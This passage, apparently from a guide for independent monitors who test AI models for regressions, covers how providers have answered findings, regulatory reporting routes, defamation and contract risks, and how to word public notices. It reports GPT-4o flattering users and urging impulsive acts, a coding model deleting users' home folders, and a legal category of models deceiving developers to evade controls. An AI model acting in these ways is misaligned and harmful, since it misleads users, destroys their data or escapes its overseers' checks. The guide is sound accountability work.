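Providers can take advantage of the same distinction between the model and the product built on it. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet the change of 4 March was intentional, and the company's own tests had shown that medium effort made the tool slightly less intelligent. Anthropic decided the gain in speed was worth it, and explained the choice in a message inside the tool. The statement about models may be literally true, but it didn't help customers whose code got worse. When a provider denies that "the model" has changed, the monitor should ask separately about the default settings,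 the system prompt and how the product handles long conversations.

These faults affected coding, and Anthropic doesn't report any effect on safety. But a bug that makes a chatbot forget the earlier part of a conversation could plausibly make it forget that the user had mentioned suicide.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI confirmed a regression and reversed it within days. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about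 a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May traced the fault to a stage of training in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and a monitor quoting it should say so.

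The second account also explains why OpenAI released the update. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

A provider that replies "our tests show no problem" may not have tested for the behaviour in question, so the monitor should ask whether it did. Evidence that users are happy does not refute a finding about flattery, because people often like being flattered.

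A provider may also fix the model before the monitor publishes. If a monitor had reported the flattery on 25 April and given the seven days' notice suggested earlier for an ordinary regression, OpenAI would have removed the faulty version before the notice period ended. The monitor should still have published the finding, in the past tense, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

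OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations. A monitor that finds an unannounced change in ChatGPT can quote this promise when asking OpenAI what happened.

### Partial confirmations

Many replies fall somewhere between a denial and a confirmation. OpenAI's investigation of Codex, its own programming tool, is a good example. Users had been complaining since about the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's usage figures showed no obvious problem, but it assigned a team of engineers to spend a week looking for one. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that they found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. (Tibo is Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex.)

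The team did find smaller faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. When a conversation became too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and its performance got worse with each summary. More sessions were using these summaries than before. A separate bug sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence. OpenAI also ruled out several possible causes, including two extra line breaks in the model's instructions and two months of changes to the prompts.

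The monitor should check whether the faults a provider admits are big enough to explain the decline the monitor measured. The language bug affected fewer than 0.25% of Codex sessions. Even if all of those sessions had failed, the bug could have lowered an overall score by at most a quarter of a percentage point. A monitor that had measured a ten-point fall would need another explanation and could not yet call the cause confirmed.

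OpenAI faced similar complaints in September 2026, soon after it released GPT-6 Astra. On 12 September, according to 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tibo said his team had found and fixed three faults:

- Some skills (sets of saved instructions) that people had written for earlier models ran too often, or stopped Astra from checking its own work.
- An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make Astra stop too early or answer an old message. By a rough estimate, it affected 4,000 to 5,000 users.
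- Some badly configured servers gave measurably worse answers.

This reply was unusually quick and specific, but the complaints continued. Three days later another Chinese outlet, 快科技, reported in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) that a new version of ChatGPT and Codex had reduced the problem but not ended it. Many Chinese-speaking users also believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to a weaker model.

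None of the three faults that Tibo listed would explain that. The evidence for this suspicion is thin. It comes from forum posts and from a web page where users paste in a model's answers to three challenges, and the page tries to identify the model by how it picks "random" numbers. A monitor could take the suspicion seriously enough to test it properly, with identical requests in Chinese and English from several accounts, but it shouldn't treat OpenAI's admission of three other faults as support for this one.

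If the provider confirms only part of the finding, the simplest check is to rerun the original test after the provider has made its repairs. If the score returns to its old level, the faults the provider admitted probably caused the drop. If the score recovers only partway, the monitor can publish the finding with the confirmed causes and say that they don't seem to explain the whole drop.

Some confirmations from providers are useful mainly because they let a monitor advise users. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted people's files. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers without the usual protections. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model would mistakenly delete the user's home folder. The statement doesn't compare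 GPT-5.6 with earlier models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 was worse. But a monitor could immediately tell readers which setting to avoid, which might protect them until the problem is fixed.

### Regulators and the EU's scientific panel

A monitor can also take its evidence to an authority. This is most useful when the provider doesn't answer, or when the details are too dangerous to publish.

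Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter "systemic risk" category. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model and, if necessary, ask the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

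Only the panel can issue an alert. An outside monitor can send its evidence to the panel or the AI Office, but it has no right under the Act to an alert, or even to a reply. A single regression in one chatbot may also not pose a risk "at Union level", though a serious fault in a product that tens of millions of Europeans use might. The monitor should estimate how many people in the EU are exposed, because the panel would have to judge this.

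The Act also has two complaint routes. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks product safety. Under Article 89, a company that builds its own product on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. Both routes require an alleged infringement, and a model can get worse without breaking any rule, so a monitor would need to connect its finding to a specific duty, such as the duty of providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those risks.

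### California's reporting route

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives outsiders a more direct route. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a system through which developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident". Each report includes the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies.

Few regressions would qualify. The law's definition covers four kinds of event:

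- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

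This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A chatbot that leaves out a crisis-line number for 1,500 more people a week doesn't meet the definition, even if some of them die as a result, because those deaths wouldn't come from one such incident. A classifier that has stopped blocking requests for weapons instructions doesn't meet it either, until somebody has used the instructions to cause harm on that scale.

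A report to California is also a poor substitute for publication when the public needs to know about a fault. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the office publishes only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, a public database run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors collect published reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that draws on news coverage.

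These databases mostly depend on public reports, so they are of little use during a notice period. They help more afterwards, when researchers can find the case and connect it with others. A fall in test scores without a known victim may not count as an incident. The AI Incident Database has a separate category, "issues", for harms that haven't yet happened or that nobody has detected, and many regressions would fit better there. Neither the database's editors nor the OECD repeats the monitor's tests, so an entry doesn't make the evidence stronger.

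### Before, with or instead of publication

A monitor can tell a regulator about a regression on weaker evidence than it needs to tell the public. The rule for publishing applies here too, but with smaller benefits and harms. Suppose a private report does 2 units of good if the regression is real, because officials can question the provider, and 1 unit of harm if it isn't, because it wastes their time. The monitor should then report any regression it thinks has a probability of being real above 1 / (1 + 2), or about 33%. If it is 50% sure, it can tell the regulator while it runs the replication it needs before telling the public.

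A private report can do harm if officials overreact. After the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' report in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. A monitor should therefore give an authority the same quality of evidence and the same caveats it would give the public, and say what it still doesn't know.

These choices are suggestions, since none of the laws above tells an outside monitor when to publish:

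| Finding | Official channel | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answers to suicidal users | The AI Office, if many people in the EU use the product | The same day as the provider. Publication shouldn't wait for the regulator. |
| Ordinary regression, such as more flattery | Usually only an incident database | After publication, with a link to the full results |
| Safeguard that no longer blocks a known trick for getting weapons instructions | The AI Office, or another authority that can receive the working prompts securely | Before publication, and instead of it for the prompts |
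| Event that meets California's definition | The Office of Emergency Services | At once, then an incident database after publication |
| Suspected infringement that the provider won't discuss | The market surveillance authority, or the AI Office through a company that builds on the model | With publication, or before it if the authority can act quickly |

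## Defamation, contract and loss of access

A provider that objects to a finding can sue the monitor or close its test accounts. The court cases most similar to a dispute over a published AI regression are about published criticism of a loudspeaker, a small off-road car, a treatment for premature babies and a painkiller. All four cases are American, and US law protects critics better than most other countries' law.

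In the United States, a provider that wanted to sue would probably choose from these claims:

| | Defamation | Trade libel | Breach of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The company's reputation | The product's reputation | The terms the monitor accepted |
| False statement of fact | Required | Required | Not required |
| Fault | At least carelessness, or "actual malice" if the company is a public figure | Malice, which states define differently | Not required |
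| Loss | Courts sometimes presume it | Specific financial loss | Loss that the breach caused |

*Pacira Biosciences, Inc. v. American Society of Anesthesiologists, Inc.*, a 2023 decision by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains how trade libel, also called "product disparagement", differs from defamation. A monitor's statement that a chatbot gives out a crisis-line number less often than it did in March would fall under trade libel, while a statement that the company hid this from users would fall under defamation. The second statement is riskier because it depends on what people inside the company knew, which an outsider can rarely prove.

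### Actual malice

In US law, "actual malice" means publishing a false statement while knowing that it is false, or with reckless disregard for whether it is true. It doesn't require hatred. The Supreme Court's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984) describes reckless disregard as having serious doubts about the statement's truth. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not".

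This rule matters most when a large company sues, because the company can afford to go to court over a small mistake but can't win if the mistake was honest. A famous AI provider would very probably count as a public figure, but a little-known host might not, and it might then only have to show that the monitor was careless.

It is also unclear whether the rule covers trade libel. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), neither the Supreme Court in Bose nor the appeals court in a later case about Suzuki decided this, because the companies had accepted the rule.

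Actual malice depends on what the monitor believed, so its private notes can become evidence. Suppose a monitor notes that a regression is 60% likely to be real, then announces that the chatbot has become worse. The provider's lawyers could use the note to argue that the monitor had serious doubts. The note does little harm if the monitor instead announces that scores fell on one test and that nobody has repeated the test, because the monitor has no doubt that those scores fell. Matching each claim to its evidence grade should protect the monitor as well as its readers.

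### Bose v. Consumers Union

In May 1970 *Consumer Reports*, published by the nonprofit Consumers Union, reviewed the Bose 901 loudspeaker and said that individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued for product disparagement. After a 19-day trial, the judge found that the listeners had heard the sound move along the wall between the two speakers rather than about the room. In a separate trial, another judge calculated that Bose had lost 824 sales because of the mistake, at a profit of $129 each, or $106,296, and added $9,000 for Bose's attempts to limit the damage.

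An appeals court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 1984. It held that proving a statement false doesn't prove that the writer knew it was false. Arnold Seligson, the engineer who wrote the review, had insisted at trial that "about the room" meant "across the room", and the judge hadn't believed him. But even if Seligson was stubbornly defending a mistake years later, he may not have noticed it when he wrote the review.

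The decision is reassuring for a monitor that chooses a word badly, but Consumers Union waited 14 years for it. The safest wording stays close to what the monitor counted. "The chatbot gave a crisis-line number in 301 of 430 answers" is easy to check and hard to dispute. "The chatbot abandons suicidal users" interprets the same result, and a provider could argue about that interpretation for years.

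The trial judge also thought the magazine had misled readers by calling two listeners a "panel", though this didn't entitle Bose to any money. A monitor that used two graders should state that number.

### Suzuki v. Consumers Union

A disputed test method caused Consumers Union much more trouble. In 1988 it tested the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road car, on a course that imitates a sudden swerve around an obstacle. The Ninth Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003) describes what happened:

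1. Two professional test drivers drove the Samurai through the usual course 37 times without tipping it. Both rated it at least as highly as the other cars.
2. According to a former employee, an editor then said: "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will."
3. The organisation's technical director, who wasn't a test driver, took the wheel. On his tenth run the car tipped onto two wheels, and somebody cheered.
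4. Consumers Union designed a tighter course to reproduce that swerve. The Samurai tipped on this course several times, and none of the other cars did.

*Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai "Not Acceptable" and explained the change to its test course in a long article. Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine wrote in its anniversary issue that the car "easily rolls over in turns".

A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sent it back for trial. The court decided that a jury could reasonably conclude that Consumers Union had rigged the test, given the timing of the new course, the repeated runs until the car tipped and the staff's remarks. The judges also thought it relevant that Consumers Union was in debt and had used the Samurai story to raise money. They did not themselves find that the test was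 rigged.

The court also considered how Consumers Union answered its critics. The US road safety agency had objected that crash statistics didn't support the rating and that the results depended heavily on the driver. Consumers Union published a detailed answer about the statistics, which satisfied the court. It never answered the objection about drivers, and the court said a jury could infer that Consumers Union had avoided investigating the issue for fear of what it would find.

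Eleven of the court's judges wanted to reconsider the decision. Judge Kozinski, writing for them, argued that the magazine had told readers about the new course, so they could judge whether the test was fair. He also argued that researchers should design a harder test if the first one may be too easy to reveal a fault. Kozinski's argument seems scientifically right, but the decision stood, and RCFP reported that the Supreme Court declined to review it.

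The two sides later settled the case. A notice published with Consumers Union's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* says that the organization did not retract anything or pay Suzuki. RCFP's *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* reported that each side claimed a limited victory. By September 1999, Consumers Union had reportedly spent more than $10 million defending itself against Suzuki and another carmaker, Isuzu, which is nearly ninety times the damages in the Bose case before interest.

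AI monitors often work as Consumers Union did. Someone notices a bad answer by chance, and the monitor writes new prompts to see whether it happens again. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but the monitor should write down why it is changing the test before it runs the new test. It should also decide in advance how many times to run the new prompts, and use the same number for both models.

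The Samurai tests show why equal testing matters. On the first day of the new course, the Samurai tipped twice in 17 runs. The judgment mentions only four runs by one of its rivals, the Isuzu Trooper. A car that tipped at the same rate as the Samurai would get through four runs without tipping about 61% of the time, since (15/17)⁴ ≈ 0.61. Other cars also stayed upright, so the full comparison was stronger than the Trooper's four runs alone. But a monitor that asks the new model a question 17 times and the old model only four times can easily report a regression when both models fail equally often.

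Careless remarks made things worse for Consumers Union. At a press conference, the technical director called the new course "benign" and said the other cars had got through it with a "yawn". He later admitted that "benign" wasn't accurate. One of those cars, the Trooper, had hit cones in three of its four runs. Consumers Union also mentioned the rating at least 24 more times over the next eight years, often in far fewer words than the original article. A monitor should check its interviews, social media posts and fundraising letters as carefully as the report itself.

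### Scientific conclusions as opinion

US courts usually protect statements of opinion, and two appeals courts have treated disputed scientific conclusions much like opinions. In the first case, the drug company Chiesi paid for a study of treatments for premature babies with breathing problems. The study associated a product made by ONY, a competitor, with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death than Chiesi's own. ONY sued, saying the researchers had left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital, which would have shown that the babies who got Chiesi's product were healthier to begin with.

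ONY lost. Judge Lynch (2013), in *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.*, wrote that scientific conclusions can't count as false advertising if they meet three conditions:

- The data are not fraudulent.
- The authors describe the data and methods accurately.
- Scientists legitimately disagree about the subject.

The court applied the same reasoning to ONY's other claims. It added that a claim like ONY's is weakest when the authors disclose the limits of their method and their conflicts of interest, as these authors had. Chiesi had promoted the study in a press release and sales material, which the court allowed because ONY didn't allege that the material misstated the study's conclusions.

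Pacira, the company in the second case, makes a long-acting painkiller called Exparel. In February 2021 the journal *Anesthesiology* announced on its cover that the drug "Is Not Superior to Standard Local Anesthetics" and published three articles supporting this claim. Pacira sued for trade libel, alleging that the authors had cherry-picked studies and combined them badly.

The Third Circuit dismissed the claim after considering the content of the statements, their context, and whether they could be proved true or false. It distinguished a conclusion that can be verified from one that is reliable. Pacira's complaints about the method gave readers reasons to distrust the conclusion but didn't make it a false statement of fact. The court also noted that the journal's readers were specialists who had the data and could judge the methods themselves.

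A monitor that publishes for the general public can rely on these cases only in part. According to the legal commentary *Third Circuit follows Second in protecting medical journals against trade libel claims* (2023), courts seem to treat scientific claims as opinion when they are made to experts with the details disclosed, but as fact when they appear in ordinary consumer advertising. A monitor's report falls somewhere in between, because it isn't an advertisement but most of its readers can't check a grader or a confidence interval.

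Numbers also get less protection as opinions than words like "inferior" do, because anyone can check them. Precise numbers are still better than vague wording, because they are far more useful to readers and a correct number gives a company no false statement to sue over.

Publication in a scientific journal is not a complete defence either. The Third Circuit said that conclusions drawn from falsified data can still be grounds for a lawsuit, and that an undisclosed conflict of interest may be evidence of actual malice. A monitor should disclose its funders and any work it does for the provider's competitors, and keep the model's raw answers as proof that its data are real.

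### Early dismissal in the United States

A monitor can win a lawsuit and still go bankrupt from the legal fees. Campaigners use the term SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) for a suit brought mainly to silence a critic. More than thirty US states have laws to end such suits early.

California's anti-SLAPP law is among the strongest state laws against lawsuits meant to silence critics. If a company sues over a statement on a public issue, the defendant can ask the court to strike the claim. The company then has to show a realistic chance of winning, usually before it can demand the defendant's documents or question witnesses. If it can't, it normally has to pay the defendant's legal fees.

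These laws have several gaps:

- Some states have no such law, and there is no federal one.
- Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the state laws apply in federal court.
- California's law doesn't protect a business for factual claims about a competitor's product that it makes to promote its own. A dashboard that also sells access to AI models might fall into this gap.
- A company with real evidence, such as an embarrassing message from the monitor's staff, may survive an early request for dismissal.
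- The laws don't stop a provider from closing an account or suing in another country.

### The UK and the European Union

In England and Wales, a defendant who relies on the truth of a statement has to prove that it is true, whereas in the US the company would usually have to prove it false. The Defamation Act 2013 partly offsets this difference.

Under section 1 of the Act, a claimant must show that the statement has caused serious harm to its reputation, or is likely to. For a company that trades for profit, this means serious financial loss. A large provider might struggle to show this if a monitor reports a modest fall in one test score. Serious loss would be easier to show if a major customer cancelled a contract because of the report.

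Section 4 protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. How a model handles suicidal users would almost certainly qualify as such a matter. The dispute would probably be over whether the monitor's belief was reasonable, and its earlier checks, including any invitation to the provider to reply, would help show that it was.

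The Act also protects peer-reviewed statements on scientific or academic matters. Under section 6, the statement must appear in a scientific or academic journal after the editor and at least one independent expert have reviewed its scientific merit. Fair and accurate summaries get the same protection, but a publisher who acts with malice loses it. A blog post, dashboard or unreviewed paper doesn't qualify. Peer review usually takes months, which is too slow for an urgent warning, but a monitor could publish its methods in a journal in advance. This wouldn't protect its later findings under section 6, but it would help show that the monitor had been careful.

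Section 9 makes it harder to sue in England when the defendant lives outside the UK, because the court must be satisfied that England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for the case. The UK has no general law against SLAPPs, and the provisions Parliament passed in 2023 cover only suits about economic crime. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own defamation laws.

Each EU country also has its own defamation law. Directive 2024/1069, adopted in April 2024, adds some common protection against abusive lawsuits. A defendant can ask the court to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the claimant must then show that it isn't unfounded. Courts can order the claimant to provide security for the defendant's costs, and can penalise claimants who bring abusive cases. EU countries must refuse to enforce some judgments from abusive lawsuits outside the EU.

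The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. Most cases that a US provider would bring against a European monitor qualify, but a case that a provider's Irish company brings against an Irish monitor in Dublin might not. EU countries had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law. Malta did so first, in 2024. A monitor elsewhere in the EU should check what its own country has adopted, because a defendant can't rely directly on the directive against a private company.

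### X's lawsuits against its critics

A company may prefer to sue a monitor for breach of contract rather than defamation, because a contract claim doesn't require a false statement or actual malice. Taking care to be accurate is therefore no defence to a contract claim.

X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that later tested GPT-5. CCDH had used automated tools to collect posts from X, a practice known as scraping, and had published reports that criticised how X handled hateful and false posts. X claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms of service and that the reports had driven advertisers away, but it didn't sue for defamation.

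A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 25 March 2024. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported CCDH in court, the judge ruled that X could not use its ban on scraping to avoid the high standard for a defamation claim. He also found that X was trying to punish CCDH for its criticism.

X appealed the dismissal, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical at the hearing. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information. Judges can change their minds after a hearing, so a monitor should check how the appeal ended before relying on the dismissal.

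Even if the dismissal stands, it offers monitors only limited protection. The judge objected to X claiming for damage to its reputation under a contract. A provider might do better by claiming other losses, such as the cost of extra computing or of investigating suspicious accounts. These losses should be small if the monitor pays for its API queries.

X has also filed lawsuits in several countries against Media Matters for America, a US media-monitoring group. Media Matters reported in 2023 that X showed major companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts, and X accused the group of manipulating its account to produce those results. A provider might make a similar accusation about a monitor's prompts.

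A California judge temporarily blocked X's foreign lawsuits against Media Matters, but the Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reported that X could continue its cases in Ireland and Singapore, and that Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on its defence. The court thought Media Matters had waited too long before trying to bring the dispute to California, according to Varona's *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (2025).

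The ruling was about delay and didn't decide whether the article was defamatory. A provider's terms of service often specify where the two sides must settle disputes. If such a clause would help a monitor sued abroad, its lawyers should raise it immediately.

The SPEECH Act, a US law passed in 2010, stops American courts from enforcing most foreign defamation judgments that US free speech law wouldn't allow. A monitor sued in Dublin or Singapore would still have to pay for its defence there, and the Act doesn't protect money the monitor keeps abroad.

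### Benchmarking clauses and closed accounts

Abraham and Bucknall also examined the terms of service of their nine providers. They found that six had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way:

| Terms | Providers |
|---|---|
| Ban benchmarking explicitly | Cohere |
| Restrict using the service to compete, which could extend to benchmarking | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI |
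| Neither restriction | Meta, DeepSeek, AI21 |

Cohere also had the second-highest total for disclosure in the study, so a provider can be fairly open about its updates and still forbid outsiders from checking them. The host Together AI bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

Restrictions on competing products are less of a threat to a university or charity that builds no AI, because it can argue that it isn't competing with anyone. That argument is weaker for a monitor that sells AI services or takes money from a rival provider.

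A provider can enforce these terms without going to court by cutting off access. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause of this kind. Abraham and Bucknall note that press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use the API for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the case isn't a clear example of a provider punishing criticism.

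Other rules may affect a monitor more often. Many providers forbid users to request dangerous content, bypass safeguards or automatically collect answers from the chat app. A safety test may need to do all three. A test like CCDH's, which used an account for an invented 13-year-old, may also break a rule against giving false details. An automated system could suspend the account before anyone at the company knows it belongs to a researcher.

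Losing its account can harm a monitor more than a weak lawsuit. If a provider closes the monitor's account in May, the monitor can't find out whether the model is worse in June than it was in March. Courts may not help it get the account back. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reported that a Canadian news site lost a contract claim against Meta for cancelling its Facebook account. The court relied on Section 230, a US law that shields online services when they act as publishers of other people's content. An AI provider that serves its own model's answers might not get the same protection, but its terms will probably still let it close accounts.

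A monitor can prepare for losing access by having a partner organisation run the same tests under its own account. If the provider suspends one of them, the other can continue. The monitor should not open a new account under a false name to get around a ban. Doing so would break the terms again, could expose the monitor to a claim under computer misuse laws, and would make it look dishonest in court.

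### Safe harbours for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow certain rules. Many companies make this promise to people who look for security flaws, but it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives good answers to suicidal users.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the AI Flaw Report, also calls for providers to give researchers legal protection. Such a promise would fully protect a monitor only if it also covered account suspensions, because a provider can keep a promise not to sue and still cut off access.

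Abraham and Bucknall would put the protection into regulation so that it wouldn't depend on each provider's goodwill. They suggest that researchers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Requiring no commercial purpose could exclude newspapers and paid evaluators, who do some of the most useful monitoring. A rule that excluded only the provider's competitors would prevent most abuse without excluding journalists.

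Governments have begun to encourage safe harbours for security research. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which campaigns for such protection, describes guidance that cybersecurity agencies in the US, the UK, the Netherlands and Japan published on 15 July 2026. The guidance asks software makers to promise researchers that good-faith work is authorised under anti-hacking laws, and advises against confidentiality terms that prevent researchers from ever publishing.

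The guidance isn't binding and doesn't change any law. The UK's Computer Misuse Act still had no defence for good-faith researchers in July 2026, and the government said such a defence belonged in a bill it hadn't yet published.

In the US, researchers can ask the Copyright Office for exemptions from a ban on breaking digital locks, and a new round of requests opened in 2026. An exemption might not help AI monitors much, though. In 2024 the office recommended against one for generative AI research because it thought the main obstacle was providers' control over their platforms, not copyright law.

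Until providers offer better general promises, a monitor can ask for written permission for its own tests. It should refuse any condition that lets the provider approve or delay publication of the results. If the provider says no, the monitor at least knows the risk, but it will have a harder time claiming later that it thought the tests were allowed.

### Practices that lower the risk

The rules differ by country and, in the US, by state. None of this is legal advice. A monitor should talk to a media lawyer before it publishes a serious accusation, and preferably before it starts testing.

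- **Read the terms first.** Save a dated copy of the terms for each surface, because providers change them. Look for rules on benchmarking, automated access, dangerous prompts and where to settle disputes.
- **Keep everything.** Save the test plan, every answer and the reason for each change to the method. Keep the runs that found no problem too, since they help show that the monitor wasn't hunting for a failure. Never delete records after a provider has threatened to sue.
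- **Write every message as if a judge will read it.** A joke about making a chatbot fail may look like evidence of a rigged test eight years later.
- **Publish the method with the result.** Include the prompts that are safe to release, the number of graders, the limits of the test and the monitor's sources of money.
- **Report behaviour and leave out motives.** Unless the monitor has documents to prove it, it should not say that a provider lied, hid a fault or weakened a model to save money.
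- **Keep the conditions in every short version.** A headline or chart that drops the surface, the dates or the word "signal" may make a claim that the full report doesn't support.
- **Answer each specific criticism.** If the provider objects to the grader, the monitor should test the grader and publish what it finds, even if the rest of the provider's reply is bluster.
- **Prepare for the cost.** Before publishing, a monitor should find out whether its insurance covers defamation and contract claims, in which countries, and whether it pays legal fees as they arise. A university researcher should ask whether the university will pay for a defence. A small organisation might publish jointly with a larger one that has its own lawyers.

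## Wording the notice and correcting it

The main purpose of careful wording is to leave readers with a correct belief, though it also lowers the risk of a lawsuit. Many people will see only a headline or someone else's summary, so the notice has to stay accurate when shortened.

### What a notice must contain

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The one behaviour the test measured, and what counted as a correct answer |
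| System | The surface, exact model identifier, settings, language and country |
| Dates | When each round of testing took place |
| Result | Counts with their totals, and an interval for the size of the change |
| Baseline | Where the earlier score came from |
| Evidence grade | The grade, in words that need no glossary |
| Gaps | Surfaces, languages and related behaviours that nobody tested |
| Reply | The provider's main point, or the dates on which the monitor wrote and got no answer |
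| Interests | Funders, campaigns, and any paid work for AI companies |
| Advice | What users can do now |

A model's name doesn't identify the system well enough. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault, they need to know the model, version, access channel and location (which matters because of local laws). Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed ask only for the model's name.

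Researchers often leave out the date too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that tested language models and found that only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing. Of the papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

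A change in the scoring rule can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when an older model answered the ones it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. A notice that reported a fall from 93% to 56% without explaining the rule would wrongly imply that the model had got worse.

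*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It also calls for a statement of whether the published score is the most worrying one the testers obtained under any conditions. An outside monitor should state this too.

A notice should state the gaps in the testing, even if they make the work look incomplete. Steel and colleagues reported that they tested six of the seven categories of harm in a Canadian bill and excluded child sexual exploitation because of the material's legal status. *Are you understanding what I am saying?* describes a case where an important gap was left out. In July 2002 the organisers of a large trial of hormone replacement therapy announced that the therapy's harms outweighed its benefits. They presented the result as broadly applicable and didn't mention that the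 trial had relatively few healthy women in their fifties.

### Wording that goes beyond the evidence

In April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 "IS NERFED", gamers' slang for weakened. BeInCrypto reported that the model's accuracy on a test of hallucinations (made-up facts) had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%, and that BridgeMind called this proof of "reduced reasoning levels". But the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out in Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* that the first score came from six tasks and the second from thirty. On the six tasks in both tests, the scores barely changed.

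Even a fair comparison would have justified a much weaker claim than BridgeMind made. A lower score on one hallucination test can't show that the model got worse at everything or that the provider reduced its reasoning. Anthropic did confirm real faults in Claude Code that month, but BridgeMind's comparison gave no evidence of them because it used two different sets of tasks.

BridgeMind also claimed a 98% surge in hallucinations. Based on the accuracy figures, wrong answers rose from 16.7% to 31.7%, an increase of 15 percentage points, or about 90% in relative terms. Some readers will take "98%" to mean nearly every answer was false.

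Relative changes mislead because a doubled risk may have gone from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 or from 30% to 60%. *Words or numbers?* cites the 1995 British warning about the contraceptive pill, in which a "100%" increase meant about one extra blood clot per 7,000 women.

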